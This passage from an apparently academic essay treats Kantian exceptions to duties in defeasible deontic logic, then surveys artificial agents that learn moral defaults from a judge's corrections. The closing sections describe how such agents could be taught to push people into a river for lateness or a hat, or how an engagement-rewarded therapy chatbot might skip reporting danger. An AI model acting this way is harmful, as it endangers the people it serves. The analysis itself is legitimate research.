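Stating the purpose of an act can sometimes replace stating its circumstances. Karli may not murder Jan with a knife to get a job they both want, but if Karli is a surgeon and Jan a willing patient, she may cut Jan open to save her life. Olson points out that nobody has to list surgery as an exception to a rule against harm. But Jan's willingness is a circumstance. If all surgeons cut open unwilling patients to save their lives, they would presumably save lives too, so the purpose alone doesn't explain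 why surgeons need consent. The case for lying to Bill also depends on a circumstance, that he thinks you don't know what he is. In Olson's logic, that could appear only in the description of the act or the purpose.

People can tailor those descriptions too. Olson accepts that the maxim may pass if Karli describes murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, which is accurate but incomplete. Choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgment.

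A maxim can also pass because the background facts are incomplete. Olson's test permits a maxim whenever those facts don't lead to a contradiction. If nobody has entered the fact that false promises destroy trust, the test permits Karli to make a false promise.

### Kant on lists of exceptions

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant complains that statutes often forbid something "except Nos. 1, 2, 3", where lawmakers have added the exceptions as cases came up and not on any principle. He thinks they should put the conditions into the formula of the prohibition itself. Otherwise their laws are only general, meaning that they cover many cases, while the concept of law seems to require that they cover all cases.

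Kant's example is a ban on one state acquiring another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or donation. A state that has already acquired another this way must restore the other's freedom. It may delay if acting too soon would defeat the purpose, but not forever. Brecher, in *Kant on Permissive Law*, argues that the law permits this delay rather than tolerating it as a breach, because a law cannot both prohibit something and allow people to violate the prohibition. On this reading, a state that waits for a good reason has not broken the ban and has no breach to make up for.

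Kant doesn't think every prohibition allows such conditions. The ban on interfering by force in another state's constitution, for example, is a strict law that holds whatever the circumstances. He would presumably reject John Doe's maxim too, since no principle connects a person's name with permission to lie. But his remarks don't explain how to recognise a suitable principle, and Singh's system needs a way to do so.

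### Two laws and a young killer

When lawmakers have not put the conditions into their laws, Wright wants the logic to show where they are missing. Wright's main example is the case of the minor who kills, where one statute requires punishment and another forbids it. One might try to write an exception into each rule:

- Punish killers unless they are minors.
- Do not punish minors unless they are killers.

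But then neither rule applies to a killer who is a minor, so the court has no answer. Wright instead writes the rules as defaults, each of which applies unless the opposite conclusion prevails. This gives two consistent outcomes, one in which the court ought to punish the minor and one in which it ought not to.

Wright then gives each rule a marker that records when the rule has given way. With the markers, there are three outcomes:

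| Outcome | Rule marked as qualified |
|---|---|
| Punish the minor | The ban on punishing minors |
| Do not punish the minor | The requirement to punish killers |
| No decision | Both |

A further constraint removes the last outcome by requiring a ruling. The program leaves the choice between the other two outcomes to a public authority. The marker shows which statute then needs an explicit exception.

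Wright bases this design on Kant's claim that duties cannot conflict. The claim seems false as a description of actual laws. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs, another may forbid them to stop in front of military bases, and a local agency may then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads the claim as a demand on lawmakers. In Kant's legal philosophy, people who disagree about their rights may each follow their own judgment, but no one's judgment binds the others, so they need a public authority to settle the matter. Wright thinks that if the court left the minor's case undecided, either punishing the minor or failing to would be wrongful.

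Singh counts it as a success that obligations in the system never contradict each other. For Wright's purposes this would be a defect, because lawmakers can't resolve a conflict they can't express in the logic.

Wright's example of a shooting in self-defence combines the two ways of handling exceptions. The ban on murder and the permission to use force against an attacker again lead to two outcomes. Criminal law has long treated such a killing as justified, so Wright writes self-defence into the ban on murder. The ban also keeps its marker, so that a later case involving insanity or necessity can still qualify it. But each marker doubles the number of combinations to consider, so ten markers give 1,024.

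### A lift to the airport

A smaller example makes it easier to compare exceptions inside a rule with separate defeaters. Suppose you have promised Nora a lift to the airport. You don't have to drive her if she forced you to promise, if she has released you from the promise, or if someone urgently needs you to drive them to hospital. A programmer could put all three exceptions into one rule: if you promised Nora a lift, she did not force you to promise, she has not released you, and nobody urgently needs you to drive them to hospital, drive her. Alternatively, the programmer could write four defaults in Horty's style, with Hospital ranked above Promise:

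- **Promise:** if you promised Nora a lift, drive her.
- **Threat:** if she forced you to promise, Promise is out.
- **Release:** if she has released you, Promise is out.
- **Hospital:** if someone urgently needs you to drive them to hospital, drive them there and do not drive Nora.

To make the comparison fair, we can give the theory with the single rule a separate duty to drive people to hospital in an emergency.

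| Situation | One rule | Four defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Nora forced you to promise | No duty to drive her | No duty to drive her |
| Someone needs to get to hospital | Drive them there | Drive them there |
| You have an unread message from Nora, who may have released you | No duty to drive her | Drive Nora |
| Nora is fleeing after a robbery | Drive Nora | Drive Nora |

The two versions give the same verdict when the programmer has listed the exception and you know the facts. When you don't know a relevant fact, their verdicts differ, as with the rule about undeserved pain. Until you read the message, Promise applies but the single rule does not. The programmer could remove this difference by changing the condition to "unless you know that she has released you". But then reading the message could make you withdraw the conclusion that you must drive her, so the rule would be defeasible even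 with the exception written into it.

When there are three exceptions, the two versions are about equally long. Separate defaults become shorter when many duties share an exception. For example, one default can exclude every promise made under threat. Separate defaults are also easier to extend when exceptions have exceptions. Sanwoolu discusses an example from Dancy in which causing pain is wrong, but not if it is a lawful punishment, unless the person was unjustly convicted. A programmer has to nest these conditions in a single rule, but can add a line for each when using defaults.

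Neither version covers the robbery, because nobody foresaw it. A programmer who uses defaults can add one for it and leave the others alone. Adding a condition to the single rule changes the maxim, so a Kantian then has to test the new one. In Sanwoolu's treatment of a promise made under duress, the agent revises the maxim to allow breaking such promises, then checks that everyone could act on the revised version.

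The best argument for putting exceptions into the maxim is probably that Kant's test then applies to them too. The test doesn't stop every bad exception, as John Doe's maxim shows. But a separate default such as "if you are tired, Promise is out" doesn't have to pass the test unless someone decides to apply it to defaults as well.

The separate defaults give a better account of what you owe Nora afterwards. If you drove a stranger to hospital, you presumably owe her an explanation and perhaps the taxi fare, but you owe her nothing if she threatened you or released you from the promise. Hospital defeats Promise but leaves it in place as a reason, while Threat and Release remove it. The single rule treats all three cases alike, since the duty did not apply in any of them. That fits Brecher's account of permissions, but the programmer then has to add a separate duty to make it up to Nora after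 the emergency.

With the single rule, whoever formulates the maxim controls the exceptions. For Kant this is the agent, who may be tempted to make an exception for himself. In Singh's system it is the person or program that translates a situation into a maxim, and a self-serving exception can then look like a harmless detail of the description. With separate defaults, whoever may add or rank them controls the exceptions, but other people can at least see what that person has added. Wright's markers also show which rule gave way, and Wright leaves the decision to a public authority. Leaving it to an authority suits statutes better than promises, because no court would rule on Nora's lift before her plane leaves.

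## The shipwrecked man's plank and the king's poison: Kant on necessity and hard cases

A court may have to let a killer go even though he had no right to kill. In *The Science of Right*, Kant describes a shipwrecked man who, to avoid drowning, pushes another man off a plank that can hold only one person. This isn't self-defence, because the man on the plank has not threatened anyone. Yet Kant thinks no criminal law could punish it with death, because the threat of an uncertain death sentence could not deter a man who would otherwise certainly drown.

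Kant concludes that the act is exempt from punishment but not from blame. He accuses jurists of confusing the two when they speak of a "right of necessity", and he insists that no necessity can make a wrong lawful.

### Defeating the punishment but not the ban

Defeasible deontic logic can express Kant's view with three rules:

- **Ban:** you must not kill someone who is not threatening you.
- **Penalty:** if someone breaks Ban, the court must punish him.
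- **Necessity:** if the killer would otherwise certainly have died, the court must not punish him.

If Necessity is stronger than Penalty, the theory implies that the man had a duty not to push and that the court must not punish him. The theory also contains the fact that he pushed, so it records a breach of that duty. Horty's logic would be less suitable, because it no longer derives a duty once the breach is among the facts. Necessity is addressed only to the court, so a drowning man who consulted these rules before acting would find nothing that allows him to push.

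Someone who believes in a right of necessity would instead write the last rule as "If you will otherwise certainly die, you may kill." If this permission ranks above Ban, it removes the duty. The court still doesn't punish the man, but only because he has done nothing wrong.

The two theories lead to the same sentence, but they may differ on whether a passing swimmer may hold the drowning man back. Messner-Kreuzbauer (2024), in *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, explains that in German, Austrian and Swiss law, nobody may prevent an act that necessity justifies, whereas an excuse only softens consequences such as punishment. If necessity justified the push, the swimmer would have to let it happen. These legal systems avoid this result by taking a position close to Kant's, that killing an innocent bystander is wrong even when it saves a life, though they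 may excuse the killer.

### Why no threat works

Kant's reliance on deterrence here is odd, because elsewhere he says that every murderer must die and that a court may never punish a person merely to promote some other good. Campbell (2024), in *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse*, describes the resulting dilemma. If executing a murderer is the only way to respect him as the author of his act, then excusing him because of his situation wrongs him. If punishment also exists to deter, the excuse makes sense, but it is unclear why it should override what he deserves. Campbell answers that a punishment is just only if the threat of it could have guided the person's actions. He reconciles this with the rest of Kant's theory using Onora O'Neill's idea that principles must be followable.

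The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein defended Kant's remark in *In Extremis* (2005). He argued that a threat gives someone a reason to obey only if the threatened harm is worse and more certain than the harm that obeying would bring. No threat a state can make meets that condition when obeying means drowning. As Marshall explains in *Life or Death on a Plank*, this argument doesn't depend on how sailors behave when frightened.

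Marshall accepts this point about threats but questions two assumptions. One is that execution is no worse than drowning, although a person might reasonably think it more shameful to die as a punished murderer than in an accident. The other is that the law may not appeal to a sense of honour. If either assumption is false, a threat might give the drowning man a reason to hold back, and Necessity would lose its rationale.

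Marshall also thinks that Ripstein's argument leads to a different conclusion, that the law has no jurisdiction over the man because it can't give him any reason to act one way or the other. It would then make little sense to call him guilty but excused. In the encoding, this would remove both Ban and Penalty as legal rules, leaving only a moral judgement about what he did. Ripstein's premises may imply this, but it doesn't fit Kant's text. Kant says that a right to push would make the doctrine of right contradict itself, so for him the act remains legally wrong.

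Newhouse (2023) argues in *Legal Obligation, Criminal Wrongdoing, and Necessity* that the drowning man still does wrong, because people have a duty not to attack harmless people whether or not a state has legislated about it. But a penal statute creates a duty of its own only where its threat gives everyone a decisive reason to obey, so it does not extend to the plank case. On this view, Penalty never applied, so nothing defeats it.

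The limit depends on a person's circumstances, not on his motive. Newhouse accepts that a sociopath who pushed the other man off the plank from curiosity would also escape punishment, provided he knew he would otherwise drown. That is why Necessity, as written above, doesn't mention the killer's purpose.

### A hiker in a storm

Newhouse and Ripstein disagree about a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin because she would otherwise die in a storm. Ripstein thinks she wrongs the owner but has an excuse, like the shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank. Newhouse objects that this view implies she has a moral obligation to freeze to death. Newhouse argues that property rights, unlike the right not to be attacked, depend on legislation. Since no threat of punishment could give the hiker a decisive reason to stay outside, the legislation doesn't give her a duty to do so.

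Necessity therefore cancels the punishment for killing but not the duty not to kill, whereas it does cancel the duty to stay out of the cabin. A programmer would have to label each duty as either existing without a statute or created by one, and let necessity remove only the second kind.

This division has an awkward result if you take the only life jacket on a sinking boat while it is lying next to its owner. You haven't touched her, and her right to the jacket comes from legislation, so Newhouse's argument seems to imply that you break no duty, although she drowns just as the man on the plank did. The rule that Messner-Kreuzbauer reports handles this case better because it also counts endangering innocent people as a wrong. It still permits the hiker to enter the cabin. In one real case, Austrian guardsmen were allowed to save their lives by throwing a mail bomb into a neighbour's empty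 restaurant garden.

The owner of the cabin can still claim compensation for the door. So a permitted act can leave a debt, and owing something afterwards is weaker evidence of a broken duty than it might seem.

### Five questions about suicide

In the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, on ethical duties, Kant attaches eight sets of "casuistical questions" to his accounts of particular duties. Casuistry is the study of difficult moral cases. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer 2026) reprints all eight sets. The first concerns suicide, which Kant counts as a violation of a perfect duty to oneself. He doesn't answer the questions there, but scholars have looked for answers in his other writings, his notes and his students' notes of his lectures.

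| Question | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| May you leap to certain death to save your country, like the Roman hero Curtius? | No |
| May you kill yourself before a tyrant can have you unjustly executed, like Seneca? | No, though Kant sympathises |
| Was it criminal of a king to carry poison into war in case of capture? | None known |
| Did a man bitten by a mad dog do wrong to kill himself before he could harm others? | No exception for him |
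| May you have yourself inoculated against smallpox? | No |

Schuessler (2021), in *Kant, casuistry and casuistical questions*, accepts all four of these negative answers, following the Kant scholar Yvonne Unna. Ramsauer says more cautiously that Kant answers at least three of the five questions. Oggionni (2017), in *Kantische Antworten auf Kants kasuistische Fragen*, denies that we can identify Kant's own answers. Schuessler reads Oggionni as allowing for a more lenient Kant, but Oggionni concludes that the answers a Kantian should give support a rigorist reading.

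The king is Frederick the Great of Prussia. Kant supposes that he carried the poison so that an enemy who captured him could not force him to accept ransom terms that would harm his state. Schuessler thinks condemning Frederick in print would have been too risky for Kant, and infers from the other answers that Kant privately condemned him.

As Ramsauer points out, the king's duties don't conflict by themselves, since he could stay alive and refuse the terms. They conflict only if he can't hold out against his captors. A theory that includes "if they capture me, I will give in" as a fact implies that suicide is the only way to protect the state, while one that leaves this open implies that he should live and refuse. Few people could be sure of withstanding torture, so the first theory may be more realistic. But it also lets a person escape one duty by predicting that he will break another,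 much as Chisholm's man could by deciding to stay at home.

The man with rabies faces a different problem, since willpower could not keep him harmless once the disease takes hold. Two grounds of obligation, preserving his life and protecting others, really conflict. If the lecture notes are reliable, Kant thought the ground for preserving his life prevails. This answer would be easier to accept if the man could ask someone to confine him.

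Smallpox inoculation deliberately infected people with live smallpox. It killed some of them, though far fewer than naturally caught smallpox did. Kant finds it more doubtful than going to sea, because a sailor does not cause the storm that endangers him. When a doctor later asked for his opinion, Kant drafted a reply but never finished it.

Ramsauer observes that the only obligation at stake here, to preserve one's life, seems to support both choices. A default theory would need two rules based on this obligation: "if a treatment makes you likelier to survive, have it" and "if a treatment could kill you, do not have it". Ranking duties by kind can't decide between them. In his notes, Kant treats the better chance of survival as a mere advantage, which can't outweigh a moral requirement. In effect, he classifies the first rule as an inclination and excludes it. This seems arbitrary, since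 the duty is supposed to protect survival.

### Polite lies and a servant's orders

Kant also asks whether it is a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant". He notes that this deceives nobody, and it would not be a lie by Singh's definition either. In another case, an author asks what you think of his book and will take any hesitation as an insult. Kant asks whether you may tell him what he expects to hear, and leaves the question open.

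In Kant's last example, a servant obeys an order to tell a visitor that his master is out. The master slips away and commits a serious crime, which a guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant says the servant shares the guilt, because he violated a duty to himself by lying. In his essay on the murderer at the door, Kant likewise holds liars answerable for the consequences of their lies.

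The order does not defeat the servant's duty. Seneca's case is similar. Nero had permitted him to kill himself, but on Schuessler's account Kant still thinks suicide was wrong. So neither an employer nor an emperor can add a defeater to these duties. A friend can release you from a promise you made to her, but nobody else can release you from a duty to yourself. Wright's public authority would therefore have no role here.

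### A lesser wrong to prevent a greater one

Kant comes closest to proposing an exception in his questions about sex. He takes its natural purpose to be procreation, and asks whether a married couple may have sex when the wife is pregnant or infertile. He suggests that a permissive law of reason might indulgently allow something "in itself not permitted" to prevent a still greater violation, but he doesn't say whether there is such a law.

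Brecher reads the permissive law in *Perpetual Peace* as making a state's delay lawful. Kant's wording is less tidy, because he describes the act as both forbidden in itself and permitted. One could write this as a general ban with a stronger permission to act when doing so would prevent a greater violation. The ban alone would forbid the act, but the permission overrides it in the case at hand.

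It matters a great deal who would otherwise commit the greater violation. If the couple would commit it themselves, they could instead commit neither violation. A permission that ignores this option lets people benefit from their own bad intentions. For example, a clerk determined to steal a thousand pounds could claim permission to steal ten, if that would satisfy him. To prevent this, the programmer could grant the permission only when the agent cannot avoid the greater violation by simply complying. The couple would then lose their permission too, unless they could not control themselves.

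Kant's next question is also hard to reconcile with a strict duty. Although he has placed the discussion among the perfect duties, he asks when insisting on a "wide obligation" becomes pedantry, and when one may allow the animal inclinations some latitude, even at the risk of abandoning the law of reason.

### Casuistry without latitude

In the introduction to the same book, Kant connects casuistry with imperfect duties. These duties leave latitude, so people must use judgement to apply them and arrive at a further, subordinate maxim. Schuessler's example is a maxim of giving a tenth of one's income to the poor. Someone who has already given that much may turn away a beggar who is not in immediate danger of dying. Kant doesn't require everyone to choose the same maxim, so another person might give a fifth. Kant says that duties of right are exact and don't call for casuistry.

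Nevertheless, six of the eight sets of casuistical questions concern perfect duties to oneself. Edwards's *Imperfect Duties Alone Are Duties of Virtue?* discusses a related discrepancy. Kant's introduction seems to make every duty of virtue wide, and therefore imperfect, but the first duties he then examines are perfect.

Some interpreters think Kant expressed himself badly. According to Ramsauer, David James suggests that Kant meant to link casuistry with wide duties in general, while Unna suggests that perfect duties also leave some latitude, because they forbid certain acts without prescribing others. Schuessler and Ramsauer instead distinguish casuistry from casuistical questions. Kant never calls the questions casuistry, and hardly any of them are about finding a subordinate maxim. This distinction removes the contradiction but leaves it unclear what the questions are for. They could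 serve at least three purposes, each of which a programmer would implement differently.

- *The questions fix the scope of a duty.* "Do not murder yourself" is a strict rule, and other rules determine which acts count as murdering oneself.
- *The questions admit exceptions.* "Do not kill yourself" is a default, and the questions propose stronger defaults, such as one for protecting other people, or defaults that exclude it.
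- *The questions train judgement.* The rules are already in place. Each question is a test case, and the pupil has to work out what the rules imply.

Kant's wording often supports the first reading. He asks whether Curtius's leap *is* self-murder, and whether a polite formula counts as a lie. His questions about drink also concern a boundary. He forbids people to stupefy themselves but considers allowing wine at dinner because it encourages conversation, and he asks who could measure the right amount for someone about to lose the ability to measure it. Schuessler applies the same approach to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier's act may not count as suicide, because somebody else threw the grenade, whereas Curtius jumped into the abyss unprompted.

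On this reading, however, a defeasible premise would weaken the strict rule, as it did with the ban on false promises. Anyone who can redefine self-murder can create exceptions to the rule without calling them exceptions. Schuessler thinks Kant wanted his pupils to resist such redefinitions, for example when someone redescribes a suicide as a sacrifice for the common good.

Mary Gregor defended a version of the second reading in 1963, describing the questions as a search for exceptions to general rules. O'Neill and others take them to be about conflicting grounds of obligation, which fits the case of the man with rabies. The suggested permissive law also supports this reading, since Kant says it would apply when reason's grounds conflict. A remark in *The Science of Right* supports it too, where Kant contrasts the mathematical exactness of right with ethics, which must allow "a certain latitude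 for exceptions". But the remark does not mention perfect duties, and Kant attributes this latitude to imperfect ones in the later introduction. He also does not seem to have found any exceptions to the ban on suicide, if he was looking for them.

Schuessler adds a historical argument for why Kant might have avoided weighing reasons. Earlier casuists had weighed them case by case and disagreed about almost everything, including nearly all of the 20,000 cases in a famous collection by Antonino Diana. Kant wanted perfect duties to be free of such disputes. But deciding what falls under a concept can be just as contentious. People who agree that suicide is always wrong may still disagree about the soldier and the grenade.

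The third reading has the most direct support. Kant advises ethics teachers to raise casuistical questions about every duty, so that children can test their understanding by explaining how they would solve them. In his sample lesson, a teacher asks about a harmless lie that would greatly benefit the pupil or a friend, and the pupil answers that he ought not to lie however great the benefit. Schuessler concludes that the questions about perfect duties are mainly classroom exercises, and that the right answer is usually that the duty has no exception. This reading overlaps with the first, because a pupil must know what a duty covers to apply it.

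Ramsauer objects that the exercises would be strangely difficult, since Kant scholars still disagree about the answers. Ramsauer instead reads the questions as a kind of therapy that shows people how reasonable their inclinations can look, and so helps them notice when they are inventing excuses. This reading works well for the questions about the author who wants praise and about wine, but less well for questions that aren't about what to do, such as whether pride causes ingratitude. Ramsauer argues that these also help us understand moral life.

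If Ramsauer is right, part of what a rule writer would learn from the questions is a habit of asking whether a proposed exception comes from a duty or from a wish, and this habit would not appear among the rules. If Schuessler is right, a programmer could check a finished theory by comparing its verdicts on most of the questions about suicide with Kant's. The case of the king's poison could not be used this way, because nobody knows what the verdict should be.

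## A simulated rescuer and a therapy chatbot: agents that learn default reasons

Kant wanted children to learn ethics partly by working through cases with a teacher. A few artificial agents now learn their duties in a similar way. When an agent does something wrong, a teacher tells it which act it should have performed and for what reason. Thomason doubted that anyone knows how people learn defaults from experience. This method avoids much of that difficulty because the teacher supplies both parts of a default, which tells the agent to perform the act if the reason holds.

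*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for an agent of this kind. Dargasz then built and tested one in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Both agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

### A package and a bridge

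The agent moves around a small grid with land to the north and south, water in between and a narrow bridge across it. It must carry a package from the north shore to the south shore as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent rescues them in time. If the agent steps onto an occupied bridge square, it pushes the person there into the water. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stand still, or pull someone out of a neighbouring water square.

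Baum and colleagues want the agent to learn two defaults:

- **Wait:** if someone is on the bridge, wait.
- **Rescue:** if someone is drowning, rescue them.

These duties conflict when a person on the bridge blocks the only way to a person in the water. To detect such conflicts, the program needs a list, for each duty and each situation, of the moves that could be the first step in fulfilling the duty. If no move is a first step for both duties, the program adds the fact that the agent cannot fulfill both. The rules don't have to mention each other, whereas Horty's rule about rescuing Max had to mention lunch with Emma. But the programmers have to supply the lists, and Baum and colleagues leave it to future work to have the agent learn them.

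The program then computes the proper scenarios and picks one at random if there are several. A filter, which computer scientists call a shield, allows only moves that are a first step towards fulfilling all the duties in that scenario, and the agent chooses among these moves.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose the agent has learned both defaults but no ranking, and it meets the blocked bridge.

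1. Only a move south would start the rescue, and waiting rules out a move south. The program adds to the facts that the agent cannot do both.
2. There are two proper scenarios, one with Wait alone and one with Rescue alone. The random choice happens to fall on Wait.
3. The shield removes the move south, and the agent stands still.
4. A "moral judge", which can be a person or another program, reports that the agent should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning.
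5. The program checks whether it already has the default "if someone is drowning, rescue them". It does. Otherwise it would add it now.
6. The program ranks Rescue above every default in the scenario it picked, which contained only Wait.

When the same situation comes up again, the only proper scenario contains Rescue alone, so the agent heads south and knocks one person into the river on its way to save another. An agent that starts with no defaults can acquire both rules and the ranking through corrections like this one.

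Dargasz thinks an agent that pushes someone off the bridge for this reason is arguably reasoning soundly. Many Kantians would disagree, and a judge who shared their view could teach the agent the opposite ranking just as easily. Baum and colleagues call an action *justified* if the reasons the agent has support it, and *justifiable* if the reasons that really exist support it. So an agent with a bad teacher can act wrongly and still be justified in their sense.

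The person the agent pushed is now in the water, so Rescue applies to them too. But neither default refers to the push, so the agent owes this person only the help it would owe anyone who had slipped in.

### What Dargasz built

Baum and colleagues report no experiments, but Dargasz built a prototype and a set of adjustable bridge worlds to test it in. The prototype distinguishes constraints, such as not pushing anyone, from moral tasks, such as rescuing someone. A shield can enforce constraints, but for a moral task the agent hands control to a component trained for that task.

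In the tests, the prototype learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the duties it derived from them. Dargasz also compared it with an agent trained by a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines a reward for the task with a reward for moral behaviour. The method gives the moral reward just enough weight to make every optimal strategy morally optimal. Dargasz considers the comparison encouraging for the prototype, though the experiments, which included worlds with random events and a larger grid, also exposed limits in the design and faults in the implementation.

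The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the results are evidence that the agent can learn from a consistent teacher. They don't show how it would cope with people who disagree or change their minds.

Dargasz also considers a version of the bridge world in which people who fall in cannot get out but do not drown. The agent still ought to pull them out, but the duty has no deadline. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. No finite stretch can violate a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later. Safety constraints alone therefore cannot make the agent pull anyone out.

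Olson's duty to help someone at some time has the same form. A shield could stop a machine from making false promises, but a machine could keep putting off helping people without ever triggering the shield.

### What a judge can teach

Feedback can outrank any duty in this design. The reason a judge gives must be a fact that the program can register, but it need not be moral. If the program registers lateness, a judge could report that the agent should have kept moving because the delivery was late, and the agent would then push people off the bridge to save time.

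A judge can also do this by accident, because the new default ranks above everything in the chosen scenario, including duties that had nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose the agent is correctly waiting for someone to cross, and the judge says it should have picked up a hat before the wind took it. Picking up hats now ranks above Wait. If another hat is later about to blow off the bridge and someone is standing in the way, the agent will push that person into the river to save the hat.

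Two judges who disagree can do more damage. If one ranks Rescue above Wait and the other later ranks Wait above Rescue, the ranking is circular. On Horty's definitions, each default then defeats the other whatever the agent relies on, and the only stable scenario contains neither. The agent therefore has no duty in the dilemma, so it may push one person into the water and deliver its package while the other drowns. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to later work.

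A programmer could protect a strict duty by making the program refuse any correction that ranks something above it and place every new default below it. The second measure is needed because a new default with no ranking would tie with the duty, and the agent would choose at random. A judge could still teach the agent new duties, but no correction could teach it to push anybody.

Dargasz also describes the option of keeping the duty out of the defaults and setting numerical limits instead. If the limits are zero people pushed and one person drowned, the agent may let one person drown but may never push anyone, even to save a life. If both limits are zero, the agent might have no permissible move at the blocked bridge. The man who owed money to a lender and a surgeon had a similar problem under two strict rules.

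### A message from the park

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, apply the same kind of reasoning to a therapy chatbot. The chatbot is hypothetical, and they stress that they are not recommending that anyone rush such a system into use. It starts with two defaults, the second ranked above the first:

- **Privacy:** if a piece of information is private, protect it.
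- **Wishes:** if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has expressed no wish, so the chatbot's only duty is to protect his location. It can't alert the emergency services effectively without saying where he is, so it does nothing.

An adviser then objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The adviser has the same role as the judge at the bridge, and could be a human overseer or a committee of experts. The program adds a third default:

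- **Report:** if harm is foreseeable, report it.

It ranks Report above Privacy, the only default that the message triggered. If the patient sends the same message again, the chatbot has a duty to report the danger.

Suppose he adds that he does not want the chatbot to intervene. This triggers all three defaults. Report defeats Privacy, but nobody has ranked Report against Wishes, and the chatbot cannot follow both. The reasoning part therefore lists two permissible actions, reporting the danger and respecting the patient's wish. The part of the chatbot that pursues its goals then chooses between them. It may consider how serious the danger is, whether an intervention would work and what would make for good therapy. In the example, it decides to call for help.

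In this example, Report is triggered, and so defeats Privacy, whichever option the chatbot takes. Even if the chatbot respects the patient's wish and reports nothing, it has no duty to keep his location private and could pass it to an advertiser, a consequence that Jahn and colleagues do not mention.

The adviser could settle the conflict by ranking Report above Wishes. But the defaults are general, so the ranking would cover every foreseeable harm and every wish. The chatbot might then report a patient who plans to stay up all night before an exam and has asked it not to tell anyone.

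Nobody has tested this chatbot. Jahn and colleagues cite two working prototypes by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They plan tests of a full version, including some with advice from real people.

### When no ranking settles the matter

Jahn and colleagues treat an unresolved conflict as a limited permission. The chatbot may report the danger or respect the patient's wish, but it may not ignore both. This resembles Horty's stricter "ought", under which the man who promised to dine with each twin must dine with one or the other.

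Kant could accept this if neither ground is stronger, since choosing freely between them would not be an exception to a duty. But a ranking can be missing either because someone compared the defaults and found neither stronger, or because nobody has compared them yet. The chatbot's conflict is of the second kind, because the adviser has never seen a case that involved both defaults. If Report ought to prevail, the chatbot's other goals determine whether it does its duty. If a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping patients talking, the chatbot might often respect their wishes that it not intervene, even when it ought to report.

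The program could instead pause and ask the adviser, though a patient on his way to the park may not leave time for that.

At the bridge, the agent chooses between the two duties at random, so that the delivery task doesn't affect the choice. But the program chooses again at every step, which favors pushing, because the agent can reconsider waiting but can't undo pushing somebody into the river. If nobody moves and no judge intervenes, the chance that the agent waits three times in a row is one in eight.

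### Weights instead of ranks

Another approach gives reasons numerical weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) illustrates it with a piece of cake that your mother gave you and made you promise to eat. Your hungry niece is looking at the cake, and your mother notices and releases you from the promise. Your niece stole a toy earlier today, which counts against rewarding her, but she sincerely regrets it.

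| Reason | Initial weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| For eating it: you promised | 2 | 0, because your mother released you |
| For eating it: you would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| For giving it away: your niece is hungry | 3 | 3 |
| For giving it away: she would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| Against giving it away: she stole a toy | 3 | 1, because she regrets it |

Eating the cake scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you must give it to your niece. If your mother had not released you, both options would score 4 and you could do either, since an exact tie counts as permission here too.

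Because weights add up, they can represent the man who would travel to see two old aunts but not one. A ranking would need a special rule for his case. Adding also makes weights a poor fit for strict duties. The experiments use weights between 0 and 5, so three reasons of weight 2 can together outweigh even the heaviest duty. A programmer could still protect a duty by undercutting the reasons against it. In this model, any undercutter with a positive weight reduces a reason's weight to zero, however heavy it was, so "this would kill someone" could cancel every reason based on personal gain.

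The program learns the weights from cases, but someone must first specify which considerations matter and what each one counts for or against. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each by how many cases it gets right. It then combines parts of successful sets, makes random changes and repeats this for 100 rounds. With 200 training cases, it gave the right answer in about 90 per cent of new cases when there were 50 considerations, and in over 80 per cent when there were 100.

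A computer generated all of these cases and their "right" answers from weights hidden from the learner. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover the verdicts of a known system of weights, not whether people's moral judgements fit such a system. In a doctoral thesis, Streit has also used the weighing model as the basis for an agent that learns norms, and tested its accuracy and robustness.

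The learner receives only verdicts, whereas the judge at the bridge also gives reasons. Different sets of weights can produce the same verdicts on every training case but different verdicts on a new one. Weights also make it harder to say who allowed a duty to be defeated, because there may be no one who decided how much a promise should count.

### Calling the behaviour moral

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when it makes sense to call a reinforcement learner's behaviour moral. They mention the weighing approach and Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) among the few proposals in the field that use the idea of a normative reason. They mainly require a moral standard separate from the agent's own goals. On their account, an action is moral if it belongs to a strategy that does best by that standard.

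Meeting this requirement doesn't make the standard a good one. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It gets a reward of 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical, so its best strategy is to ask first and then do as it is told. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that in one of these situations, the design makes killing three people the morally right thing to do. A moral judge with terrible views would affect the agent at the bridge in much the same way.

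Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise a later system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for ranking values in a fixed order. A drowning child matters more than a dinner promise, but in another situation the promise might matter more than the child's welfare. They do not discuss the bridge agent or the chatbot, but the objection applies to both, since each uses a single ranking for all situations. Horty's logic can avoid this by letting the ranking depend on further reasons. A Kantian might want the ranking to stay fixed, at least where it puts a debt above a friend's need.

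They also object that the system can rank success at the agent's task above some moral values. They think it would be more natural for task success to rank last and decide only between morally acceptable options. Jahn and colleagues' design does this, if both of the chatbot's options are morally acceptable.

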